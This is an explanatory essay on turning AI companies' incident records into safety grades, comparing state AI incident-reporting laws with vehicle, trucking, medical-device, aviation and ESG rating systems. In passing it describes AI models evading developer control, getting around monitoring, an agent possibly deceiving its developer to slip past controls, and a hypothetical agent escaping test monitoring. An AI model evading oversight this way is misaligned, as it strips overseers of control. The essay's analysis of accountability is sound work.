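A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

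Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

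The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) shortens the main deadline to 72 hours from when the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version, signed on 27 March 2026, aligned some key definitions with California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours and uses California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. Its reporting duty starts on 1 January 2027, and only its requirements for a published safety framework and an outside audit start later, in 2028.

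These thresholds are so high that the reports would leave out nearly everything in a company's current record. The Tumbler Ridge shooting killed eight people, well short of 50, and OpenAI hadn't lost control of ChatGPT. Grok's sexualised images and the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides almost certainly fall outside the definition too. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get past its controls. Most companies will presumably report nothing in most years, and raters can't use an absence of reports to tell a careful company from a careless one.

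### Why secret reports can't support a grade

All three states exempt the incident reports from their public records laws. Authorities may pass reports to other parts of government, but the public will get only a yearly summary with "anonymized and aggregated information". Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. CalMatters (2025) wrote that the law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility".

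The California Legislature found that the incident reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. For example, a detailed account of how a model got around its monitoring could help someone repeat the incident. This risk is a good reason to withhold technical details, at least for a while, but a much weaker reason to withhold the company's name a year later.

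Without developers' names, a rater can't assign the incidents to anyone. Suppose California's first summary lists four incidents, and OpenAI has already acknowledged one of them. The other three could all belong to OpenAI, to one rival, or to three different companies. Because so few companies train frontier models, people will be tempted to guess, and a rater who guesses wrong would penalise a company for another company's incident.

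Adding the states' summaries together wouldn't work either. A developer may have to report the same incident to California, New York and Illinois, and nobody can remove the duplicates from three anonymous totals. The summaries may also cover incidents that only a member of the public reported.

A rater can still use these laws by asking each company how many critical safety incidents it has reported, and to whom. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, which would probably cover a false answer. The rater can then roughly check the answers against the total in the state's summary. If the summary lists five incidents and the companies together disclose two, they may have withheld the other three. The periods must match, though, and the total may include reports from the public or from companies outside the rating. The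 rater shouldn't divide the missing three among the companies, but can publish which ones refused to answer.

Two other kinds of document, audit reports and court records, will name companies. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and to publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must check whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, which has to cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The audits would provide evidence about a developer's conduct even in a year without incidents. If a state's attorney general sues a developer for failing to report an incident, the court case should be public.

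### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. Its order covers self-driving vehicles and cars with driver-assistance systems that need an attentive driver, such as Tesla's Autopilot. Companies must report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the outcome was serious enough.

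Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For self-driving vehicles, they must also file monthly reports of lesser crashes that cause more than $1,000 in property damage. NHTSA publishes the reports with the company's name, although companies can ask it to withhold some details as confidential business information.

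The order requires reports whether or not the press is interested, and everyone knows the reporting threshold in advance. A company must report a crash that meets the threshold even if it thinks another driver was at fault. Its record therefore includes crashes such as a robotaxi being hit from behind at a red light, so someone still has to read the descriptions before blaming the company.

NHTSA warns that it does not adjust the figures for the number of vehicles or the miles they drive, and that companies differ in how much they know about their crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers may learn of a crash only when a customer complains. A comparison of driver-assistance systems could therefore make Tesla look worse just because it learns of more of its crashes. Robotaxi companies run their own fleets and should hear about nearly every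 crash, so comparisons between them are more reliable.

The mileage needed to calculate crash rates has to come from another source. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report their mileage, and Waymo publishes the miles its cars travel without a human driver. Researchers at Waymo used 56.7 million of these driverless miles, up to January 2025, to compare its crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo has an interest in the result, but outsiders can check the crashes against NHTSA's data. Nobody could calculate and check a similar rate for a chatbot, because developers don't publish comparable figures for incidents or use.

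Even under this system, counts from different years may not be comparable, because the June 2025 version stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only qualifying consequence was that a vehicle needed towing. A carmaker's count could fall after that change without its cars getting safer, so a rater comparing the periods before and after it should apply the newer, narrower threshold to both.

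### Safety scores for trucking companies

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) goes further and turns the records of American trucking companies into scores. Most of the data come from police and roadside inspectors, so companies have less chance to hide anything. A crash counts if someone dies or needs medical treatment away from the scene, or if a vehicle has to be towed.

Under the agency's long-standing method, the crash score starts with this calculation:

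crash measure = Σ (severity × recency) / (number of trucks × mileage adjustment)

Severity is 1 for a crash that only required a tow and 2 for one that killed or injured someone, with an extra point if hazardous material escaped. Recency is 3 for the past six months, 2 for the six months before that and 1 for the year before that. Suppose a company with 20 trucks and ordinary mileage had an injury crash three months ago and a tow-away crash 18 months ago. Its measure is (2 × 3 + 1 × 1) / 20 = 0.35. A company with 100 trucks, ordinary mileage and the same crashes would get 0.07. FMCSA then ranks each company's crash measure against those of companies with a similar number of crashes, leaving out companies with fewer than two crashes in two years.

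A rater of AI companies might want to build something close to this, so the criticism of it is useful. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the scores in a 2017 report, *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement*. The panel thought the general approach was sound but found that many of the details, including the severity weights for violations, were based more on judgement than on evidence. It also wanted better data on miles travelled and on crashes, and noted that states differed in how they inspected trucks and recorded violations.

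The panel recommended trying item response theory, a statistical method best known for scoring exams. It treats a company's safety culture as a hidden trait and each kind of violation as a question that reveals the trait more or less well, so the data determine how much each violation counts. FMCSA worked on such a model but chose simpler weights instead. It announced in 2023 that it would not adopt the model, largely because it was too complex for companies to understand or check. That was a fair reason, since a company can't easily learn from a score it can't reproduce. The method would be even harder to justify for AI raters, who have far fewer incidents per company than FMCSA has inspections.

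The longest dispute is about crashes that a company couldn't have prevented. Trucking companies objected that a crash worsened a company's score even if a drunk driver had crossed into the truck's lane. FMCSA replied that past crashes help to predict future ones, whoever was at fault. Both points can be true, because a company whose trucks drive at night on dangerous roads may have more crashes of every kind without being careless. Inspectors can reasonably use a score that includes all crashes to decide which companies to inspect, but a score that readers will take as a judgement of conduct should leave out the crashes a company couldn't have prevented.

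In 2017, FMCSA made a partial concession by starting a trial in which companies could submit police reports for certain types of crash. It made the programme permanent in 2020. If reviewers decide that a crash was not preventable, the agency leaves it out of the score but keeps it on the public list with a note. This resembles the control rule for AI incidents, but companies choose which crashes to submit, so those with more staff for paperwork may get better scores. It would be fairer for AI raters to review every serious incident for every company.

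The public has not been able to see the final rankings for freight companies since 2015, when Congress had them taken down and ordered the National Academies' review. Most of the underlying crash and inspection records remain public under the companies' names. This may be a better arrangement than California's, since outsiders can at least calculate their own rankings.

### Medical device reports

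Medical device manufacturers must normally tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline normally applies when a device has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days. The FDA receives over two million reports a year and publishes them in a searchable database, with the names of the manufacturer and the product.

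Although these reports are legally required and give names, the FDA warns against using them on their own to calculate how often a device fails, track that rate over time or compare devices. Many events go unreported, some reports are wrong or incomplete, and a report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm. The database also doesn't show how many people use each device.

The FDA's reports therefore have much the same defect as counts of AIID entries by developer, although they come from a compulsory system. They help people notice new kinds of failure. A rater could use similar reports on AI to find incidents for a case file, but not to rank companies by the number of reports.

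Exemptions can also distort the record. For about two decades, until 2019, the FDA let some manufacturers report certain well-known problems in summaries that did not appear in the public database. Anyone using the database to compare companies at the time could have mistaken an exemption for a good safety record.

### Aviation reports without names

By contrast, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has let pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and dangerous situations in confidence since 1976. NASA, which doesn't regulate them, removes the names of people and companies and blurs details, such as dates, that could identify them. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), will normally waive the penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

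People admit things to NASA that they would probably never tell the regulator. The tradeoff is that the public can learn that crews keep misreading a certain instruction, but not which airline they work for. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also doesn't show how common a problem is.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. The paper suggests using separate systems for the two goals. Aviation has many systems, including at least eight voluntary programmes that the FAA runs for different groups of workers, from flight attendants to technicians. One study estimated that FAA systems received reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, with information from at least ten sources besides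 the main one.

The American AI laws combine the two designs oddly. They require reporting and punish companies that don't report, as an accountability system would, but they keep the names secret, as NASA does. Secrecy is easiest to defend when it encourages people to volunteer information, and a developer that faces a fine needs less encouragement. It may still help a little, because developers decide for themselves whether they have a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred and may report more readily if their names stay secret.

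### Which features AI reporting has

The older systems made it possible to compare companies because they required every company to report, set a fixed threshold for reporting, named the companies publicly and had a measure of exposure.

| System | Duty on all firms | Fixed threshold | Public names | Exposure figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For some firms, from other sources |
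| Trucking scores | Yes, mostly through police and inspectors | Yes | Yes | Yes, though rough |
| Medical device reports | Yes | Partly, since firms judge the cause | Yes | No |
| NASA aviation reports | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for the most capable models | No | No | No |
| State AI laws | Yes, for frontier models | Mostly, but very high | No | No |

AI incident reporting has most of the first feature, at least for the companies that raters usually grade. The states have something close to the second, but they set the threshold at a level where it will rarely matter. Nobody has the other two, company names and a measure of exposure. Names would be easier to add, because the authorities already have them and could publish the company and a short description after a delay. Exposure would take more work, since every company would have to measure use in the same way.

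Incident reports that name the developer would still be useful without data on how much its systems are used. The FDA's experience suggests that people would misuse the counts, but a rater with a case file can judge how a company handled a particular incident without knowing the incident rate. An official account of the cause and the company's response, even a redacted one, would be better evidence than most of the news articles that raters rely on now.

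## Turning the record into a grade

A rater who has cleaned a company's incident record can turn it into a grade in four main ways: add up weighted incidents, cap the grade of any company with a confirmed severe event, give reviewers a case file, or check only whether the company's stated safeguards worked. Combining a case file with a cap is probably best. Weighted scores are still worth calculating, mainly because they show how easily the ranking of two companies can change.

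Investors have faced the same choice for years. Financial data firms sell them "controversy ratings", which score companies on reported scandals such as oil spills, bribery and deaths at work. These are usually part of wider ratings of environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. According to PRI, the investor network behind the Principles for Responsible Investment, half of its signatories used data providers or benchmarks in 2025 to identify harm to people. The data firms publish much of their methodology, so a rater of AI companies can learn from it.

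### A weighted score

A weighted score gives each incident points according to its severity and adds them up:

score = Σ (incidents at each severity level × weight of that level)

This method requires more from the data than the other methods do. The list has to be complete and free of duplicates, every incident needs a severity rating, and calculating a rate also requires a usage figure. Any error in these directly affects the result.

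The weights are a moral judgement that no data can settle. Dan Neale of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks large companies on sustainable development, told Aviva Investors (2021) that nobody wants to declare 300 cases of sexual harassment equivalent to four deaths. But Neale added that a ranking needs some such choice, and that whoever makes it should explain it openly.

Some weights also measure publicity. In one of its checks, *Buyer Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Environmental Governance and Supplier Environmental Controversies* (2026) scored suppliers by weighting each incident from 1 to 3 for severity and reach, meaning the influence of the outlet that reported it. Anyone rating AI developers should leave reach out, because wider news coverage of a failure doesn't increase the damage to its victims.

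The incidents in that study came from RepRisk, a data company that screens over 150,000 sources in 30 languages every day. RepRisk's own index runs from 0 to 100 and rises with each incident according to its severity, its reach and whether the issue is new for the company being rated. RepRisk normally records an incident once, but adds it again if the story develops, a more influential source picks it up, or it reappears in the same country after six weeks. Repeat entries suit an index of reputational risk, which is what RepRisk says it measures, but in a safety grade they would count one death several times.

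The index also falls with time. It stays level for 14 days after a significant incident, then drops by 25 points every two months until it reaches 25, and by 25 points every 18 months after that. A company at 75 that stays out of the news would fall to 25 in about four months and to zero in under two years, whether or not it had fixed anything.

A company could game a weighted score in several ways. It could argue that its incidents should be merged or rated less severe, and a large legal department would help. It could inflate its user numbers by adding its chatbot to an app that people already open every day. If older incidents count for less, it could also gain by disclosing them late. Raters can prevent this by measuring an incident's age from the day the public learned of it.

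### A cap after a severe event

Under a cap, a company can't get a grade above, say, a C while it has a confirmed severe incident on its record. The rater needs much less data, because only the worst incidents matter. Duplicates are harmless too, since counting an event twice doesn't change how severe the worst one is.

The closest published model is the controversy score from MSCI (2026), a company that sells indexes and ratings to investors. MSCI scores each case from 0 to 9 and gives the rated company the score of its worst case. In the table, the lower number applies if the company was directly involved and the higher one if its role was indirect.

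| Severity | Ongoing | Partially concluded | Concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Severe | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| Moderate | 4 or 5 | 5 or 6 | 6 or 7 |
| Minor | 6 or 7 | 7 or 8 | 8 or 9 |

MSCI sets severity by combining the nature of the harm with its scale. A death counts as "very serious" harm, but harm to fewer than ten people is usually "low" in scale, so a single death is usually a moderate case. If a chatbot contributed to one user's death, the company might therefore get a 4. If the victim belonged to an especially vulnerable group or the company tried to cover the event up, MSCI would raise the severity by one level, which would lower the score from 4 to 1. MSCI usually treats a company's role as indirect when outsiders misuse its product. That seems too lenient for an AI developer whose staff saw the misuse and did nothing.

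A cap's main weakness is that it ignores everything except the worst event. Once a company's grade has been capped, further severe incidents don't lower it. MSCI used to lower scores for patterns of cases, but it dropped that rule in October 2025.

A cap is also harder on large companies. If severe events happen on average once a year for every 600 million users, a company with 600 million users has a 63% chance of at least one in a given year. An equally careful company with 100 million users has a 15% chance.

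The rater also has to decide when to lift the cap. MSCI can close a very severe case three years after the last reported criticism, whatever the company has done since, and it removes the case from the company's profile a year later. But continued criticism can keep a case open long after a company has changed. Aviva Investors reported in 2021 that Volkswagen still had a score of zero for its 2015 emissions scandal despite significant changes to its organisation.

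Both problems come from using press attention to decide whether a case is over. This method also gives companies a reason to keep people from talking to the press, for example by making a family's silence a condition of settling a lawsuit. An AI rater could instead lift the cap once an independent party has tested the repaired safeguard. Companies would still have an incentive to keep incidents from being confirmed, so the rater should list severe alleged incidents next to the grade, even though they don't trigger the cap.

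### A case file judged by reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's index uses incidents as a case file. For that purpose, detailed evidence about a few serious events matters more than a complete list.

Reviewers can see how a company responded to its failures, which a score may miss. Aviva Investors gives the example of Airbus and Boeing, which both had low scores in 2021, mainly because of past controversies. Airbus had paid a €3.6 billion fine for bribery, admitted wrongdoing and appointed a new chief executive and finance chief. After two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX, Boeing had blamed two former employees and kept largely the same management.

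The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark judges how a company responds to an allegation without deciding whether the allegation is true. This gives the benchmark some protection from lawsuits and lets it use cases that no court has settled. But a safety grade based on this method could reward a company for responding well to a disaster it should have prevented. A good response may also do little for the victims. Neale estimated that perhaps 3% of the cases the benchmark looks at included a remedy that satisfied the people affected.

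Reviewers can disagree about the same file, and a famous case may influence them more than an equally serious one they have never heard of. Reviewers also depend on whoever wrote the file. Companies can take advantage of this by publishing polished accounts of their incidents, which will often be the most detailed source available.

Raters can avoid being swayed by a polished account if they check every account for the same basic contents. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* calls for a company to explain what happened, why it happened, how it has repaired the harm and how it will prevent a recurrence. When a Knightscope security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a Californian shopping centre in 2016, the company apologised and pointed out that its robots had travelled over 25,000 miles without a reported incident. According to the database, the company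 gave few details about preventing another collision. A rater could record that gap in the case file and ask the company about it again before the next edition.

### A check on stated safeguards

The narrowest method compares each incident with what the company promised beforehand. For example, if a company said it monitored its agents during testing and one escaped, the rater checks whether the monitoring caught it. This requires a dated copy of the promise and enough evidence to tell what happened. The rater then marks each safeguard as "worked", "failed", "not tested" or "unclear".

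This method avoids severity weights and usage figures, and it produces criticism that a company can act on. OpenAI took days to notice the attack on Hugging Face, which is evidence about its monitoring regardless of how much damage the attack did.

However, the results can't show how often a safeguard fails, because AIID records few of the cases in which one worked. A safeguard that failed once in ten attempts could look the same in the database as one that failed once in a million.

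The easiest way to game the check is to promise very little. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai had published no safety framework, and it urged Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish full ones. It also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. A company that weakens a promise before an incident can't be marked down for breaking the original. To counter this, raters can list a few safeguards that every developer should have, such as monitoring agents and responding to threats of violence, and record a missing safeguard as a failure when it would probably have prevented the harm.

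### Two invented companies

The choice of method matters even when everyone agrees on the facts. Company A has 30 database entries and 600 million users. Company B has nine entries and 100 million users. The rater cleans both records in the same way:

| Stage | A | B | A as a multiple of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries found | 30 | 9 | 3.3 |
| After removing duplicates | 19 | 6 | 3.2 |
| After dropping events with no shown link to the company | 15 | 5 | 3.0 |
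| After dropping composite entries | 12 | 5 | 2.4 |

Cleaning removes 60% of A's entries and 44% of B's, so the difference between them is smaller than it was in the raw counts. A's three composite entries still belong in the notes because, as Paeth and colleagues point out, harm spread thinly across society is among the most pressing to identify.

Of the remaining incidents, A has ten minor and two serious, and B has three minor and two serious. If a minor incident is worth 1 point and a serious one 10, A scores 10 + 20 = 30 and B scores 3 + 20 = 23. If a serious incident is worth only 3 points, A scores 16 and B scores 9.

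| Method | A | B | Worse record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | 12 | 5 | A |
| Weights of 1 and 3 | 16 | 9 | A |
| Weights of 1 and 10 | 30 | 23 | A |
| Serious incidents only | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| Incidents per 100 million users | 2 | 5 | B |
| Weights of 1 and 3, per 100 million users | 2.7 | 9 | B |
| Weights of 1 and 10, per 100 million users | 5 | 23 | B |
| Serious incidents per 100 million users | 0.3 | 2 | B |

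Company A is worse on nearly every total and Company B is worse on every rate, so someone who wanted to embarrass either company could find a defensible formula that makes it look worse.

A few conclusions hold under all these choices. A has more recorded incidents than B, and the two companies have the same number of serious ones. B has 2.5 times as many recorded incidents per user as A if all incidents count equally, and up to 6 times as many if only serious ones count. Even with the uncleaned entries, B's rate is 1.8 times A's.

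B's products aren't necessarily more dangerous. If serious incidents were equally likely per user at both companies, B would still have at least two of the four serious incidents about 10% of the time. The full counts match those of the two developers compared earlier, so chance or uneven reporting could explain the difference in full counts too.

Reclassifying one incident could put A's weighted total below B's. Because both companies have two serious incidents, A's total is 7 points higher whatever weight a serious incident gets. But if the two severity raters disagree about one of A's serious incidents and finally call it minor, A's score under the 1 and 10 weights falls from 30 to 21, below B's 23.

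Capping grades at C would treat companies A and B alike if both have a confirmed serious incident. To distinguish them, the rater needs to know what happened. Suppose both of A's serious incidents involved users who had threatened violence. A had promised to review such threats within a day, but it left the threats in the second case unreviewed for nine days, even though the first case had happened five months earlier. B's two incidents had different causes. B repaired both faults within two weeks, and an outside tester confirmed the repairs, but B had never published any safeguards.

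A check on promises alone would record a failure for A and none for B, only because B had promised nothing. Reviewers with the full case file could criticise B's silence and still conclude that A's conduct was worse, because A knew about its weakness and left it in place. Three reviewers might give A two Ds and a C, and B two Cs and a B. If the cap still applies because of B's other obligations, such as compensating the victims, the B grade becomes a C.

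The rater could then publish a D for A, with a range of D to C, and a C for B. It should also publish "not enough evidence" on whether A or B causes more harm per user. These findings are compatible because the grades reflect how the companies behaved in known cases, not how often harm occurs.

### How far controversy ratings agree

Established raters have far more staff than any AI safety index, yet their results differ widely. Aviva Investors compared MSCI's scores with those of ISS, another large provider. MSCI gave its worst score to 28 of 6,969 companies, and ISS gave its worst to 107 of 3,820. Only seven companies were on both lists. The overlap must be small partly because the providers cover different companies, but Aviva Investors attributes it to methods that measure different things. A company with a bad score from one provider could therefore quote a better one from another.

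The wider market has a similar problem. The OECD's *Behind ESG ratings* examined over 2,000 metrics from eight rating products and, according to PRI, found little agreement on how to measure companies' human rights performance.

The news coverage behind these ratings is also uneven. Stäbler and Fischer (2020), in *Media Bias in Reporting on Corporate Scandals*, studied how 77 leading outlets in five countries covered 1,054 cases of corporate misconduct. Outlets reported misconduct 39% more often when the company had a popular, well-known brand and 80% more often when the company was foreign. They were 45% less likely to report it when they had a close advertising partnership with the company. German editors interviewed for the study believed that advertising did not influence their coverage.

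Media coverage of controversies also varies with language. Ralf Barkemeyer, Christophe Revelli and Anatole Douaud studied the media sources behind controversy ratings. Mirova's *Selection Bias in ESG Controversies as a Risk for Sustainable Investors* reports their finding that companies based in English-speaking countries were five times as likely as the average company to be covered in a controversy, and those based in French-speaking countries were three times as likely.

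These findings suggest that Western newspapers may be especially interested in misconduct by a Chinese company like DeepSeek once they hear of it, but may never hear of most incidents in China. A rating that relies on those newspapers could therefore miss most of these incidents. The French result suggests that language may be less of an obstacle for Mistral than for Chinese developers. None of this research was specifically about AI developers, so a rater shouldn't use the percentages to correct scores. But it does suggest that the bias could be larger than the gap between A's and B's incident rates.

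### When a company has no entries

MSCI gives a company with no controversy cases its best score, 10, but warns that a "pass" in its related screens does not mean there have been no allegations. The OECD, quoted in Sustainable Investor's *ESG Metrics Not Sufficient*, explains that in controversy screens generally, a low number of controversies can reflect good management or "limited public attention and scrutiny".

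A company with no entries in a database may still have had serious incidents. If each serious incident has a 10% chance of reaching the database, a company with five in a year has a 59% chance of having no entries. Giving that company a top grade would mostly reward it for attracting little attention.

"Not enough evidence" should therefore be a permitted result. A rater can decide in advance to use it when:

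- nobody has searched the press in the company's main languages;
- the company has few users, or its usage is unknown, and it has no confirmed incidents;
- most of its possible incidents have no identified developer;
- reasonable choices about the evidence would move the grade by more than two full letters.

If a company receives no grade, the published result should state which reason applies. Otherwise, a secretive company could present the missing grade as approval, and companies would have an incentive to limit what is recorded about their incidents. If a company has refused to answer questions about its incidents, the rater should record that under transparency.

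When a company has no incident grade, publishing a range for its overall score is also more honest than publishing the average of its other grades. For example, a company might be graded from 0 to 4.3 in six equally weighted domains and average 2.0 in the five other than incidents. Leaving out incidents would give it 2.0 overall, a C on the AI Safety Index's scale, as if its incident record were exactly as good as the rest. With the worst and best possible incident scores, its overall score would range from 1.67 to 2.38, or from a D+ to a C+.

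### Replies, records and corrections

Before publishing a grade, a rater should send the company the list of incidents, the evidence for each and the proposed grade. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) already places a similar duty on raters of ESG performance. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, explains in *Application of two working day notification period* (2025) that a rater must notify the company at least two full working days before first issuing a rating on or after 2 July 2026. If a rater updates an older rating after that date, the company should get at least one chance to check the facts.

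An AI safety grade may well fall outside this regulation. Two days is also too short for a company to search its logs, and two weeks seems more reasonable. Some providers also communicate with companies between editions. ISS STOXX's *Norm-Based Research* describes updating assessments through dialogue with companies and other stakeholders. S&P Global's *MSA Methodology Guidebook* describes reviewing cases throughout the year so that companies can respond sooner, and scores may change every month.

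The right of reply introduces its own bias, because companies correct only the errors that hurt them. Alibaba would have had little reason to point out that the AI Safety Index credited it with safeguards that apparently belonged to Z.ai. Raters still need their own fact-checker, and they should also give victims or their representatives a chance to comment.

Companies may also use the reply to apply pressure. Neale warned that small organisations may hesitate to raise allegations against a corporation that can afford a long legal fight. It helps if the people who negotiate with companies don't also grade them. MSCI's *ESG Research Procedures for Issuer Interaction* (2023) describes dedicated teams that handle companies' inquiries, with rating staff typically joining only for complex questions of method. A small AI rater could have one person collect the replies and pass only the factual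 corrections and their evidence to the reviewers. The rater can publish the company's full reply online next to the grade.

A rater should log each decision to merge, drop or assign an incident, recording the database entries concerned, the evidence, the reason and the date. Atherton and McGregor ask AIID's editors to leave a brief note when they depart from the usual rules on matters such as attribution or the boundary of an incident. A rater's log should cover ordinary decisions as well, since even those can change a company's total.

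A dispute over MSCI's main ESG ratings shows why the log should be public. In 2026, four academics alleged in a working paper that an internal committee was overriding rating changes produced by MSCI's model, possibly to stay in line with competitors. In *What a Recent Working Paper Gets Wrong About MSCI ESG Ratings*, MSCI (2026) rejected the claims and said the academics had been unable to reconstruct its scores accurately. If outsiders could see every override and the reason for it, they could check such an allegation without reconstructing the scores. An AI rater has perhaps a few hundred decisions to publish, so publishing them would take little work.

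Old grades, like old severity scores, should stay visible with their dates and the reason for any change. Suppose an inquiry finds that one of A's two serious incidents involved another company's model. Under the 1 and 10 weights, A's score drops from 30 to 20, three points below B's. The rater should recalculate both companies' results, tell both companies, and put the correction where readers first see the grade, so that anyone who quoted the earlier ranking can see that it changed and why.
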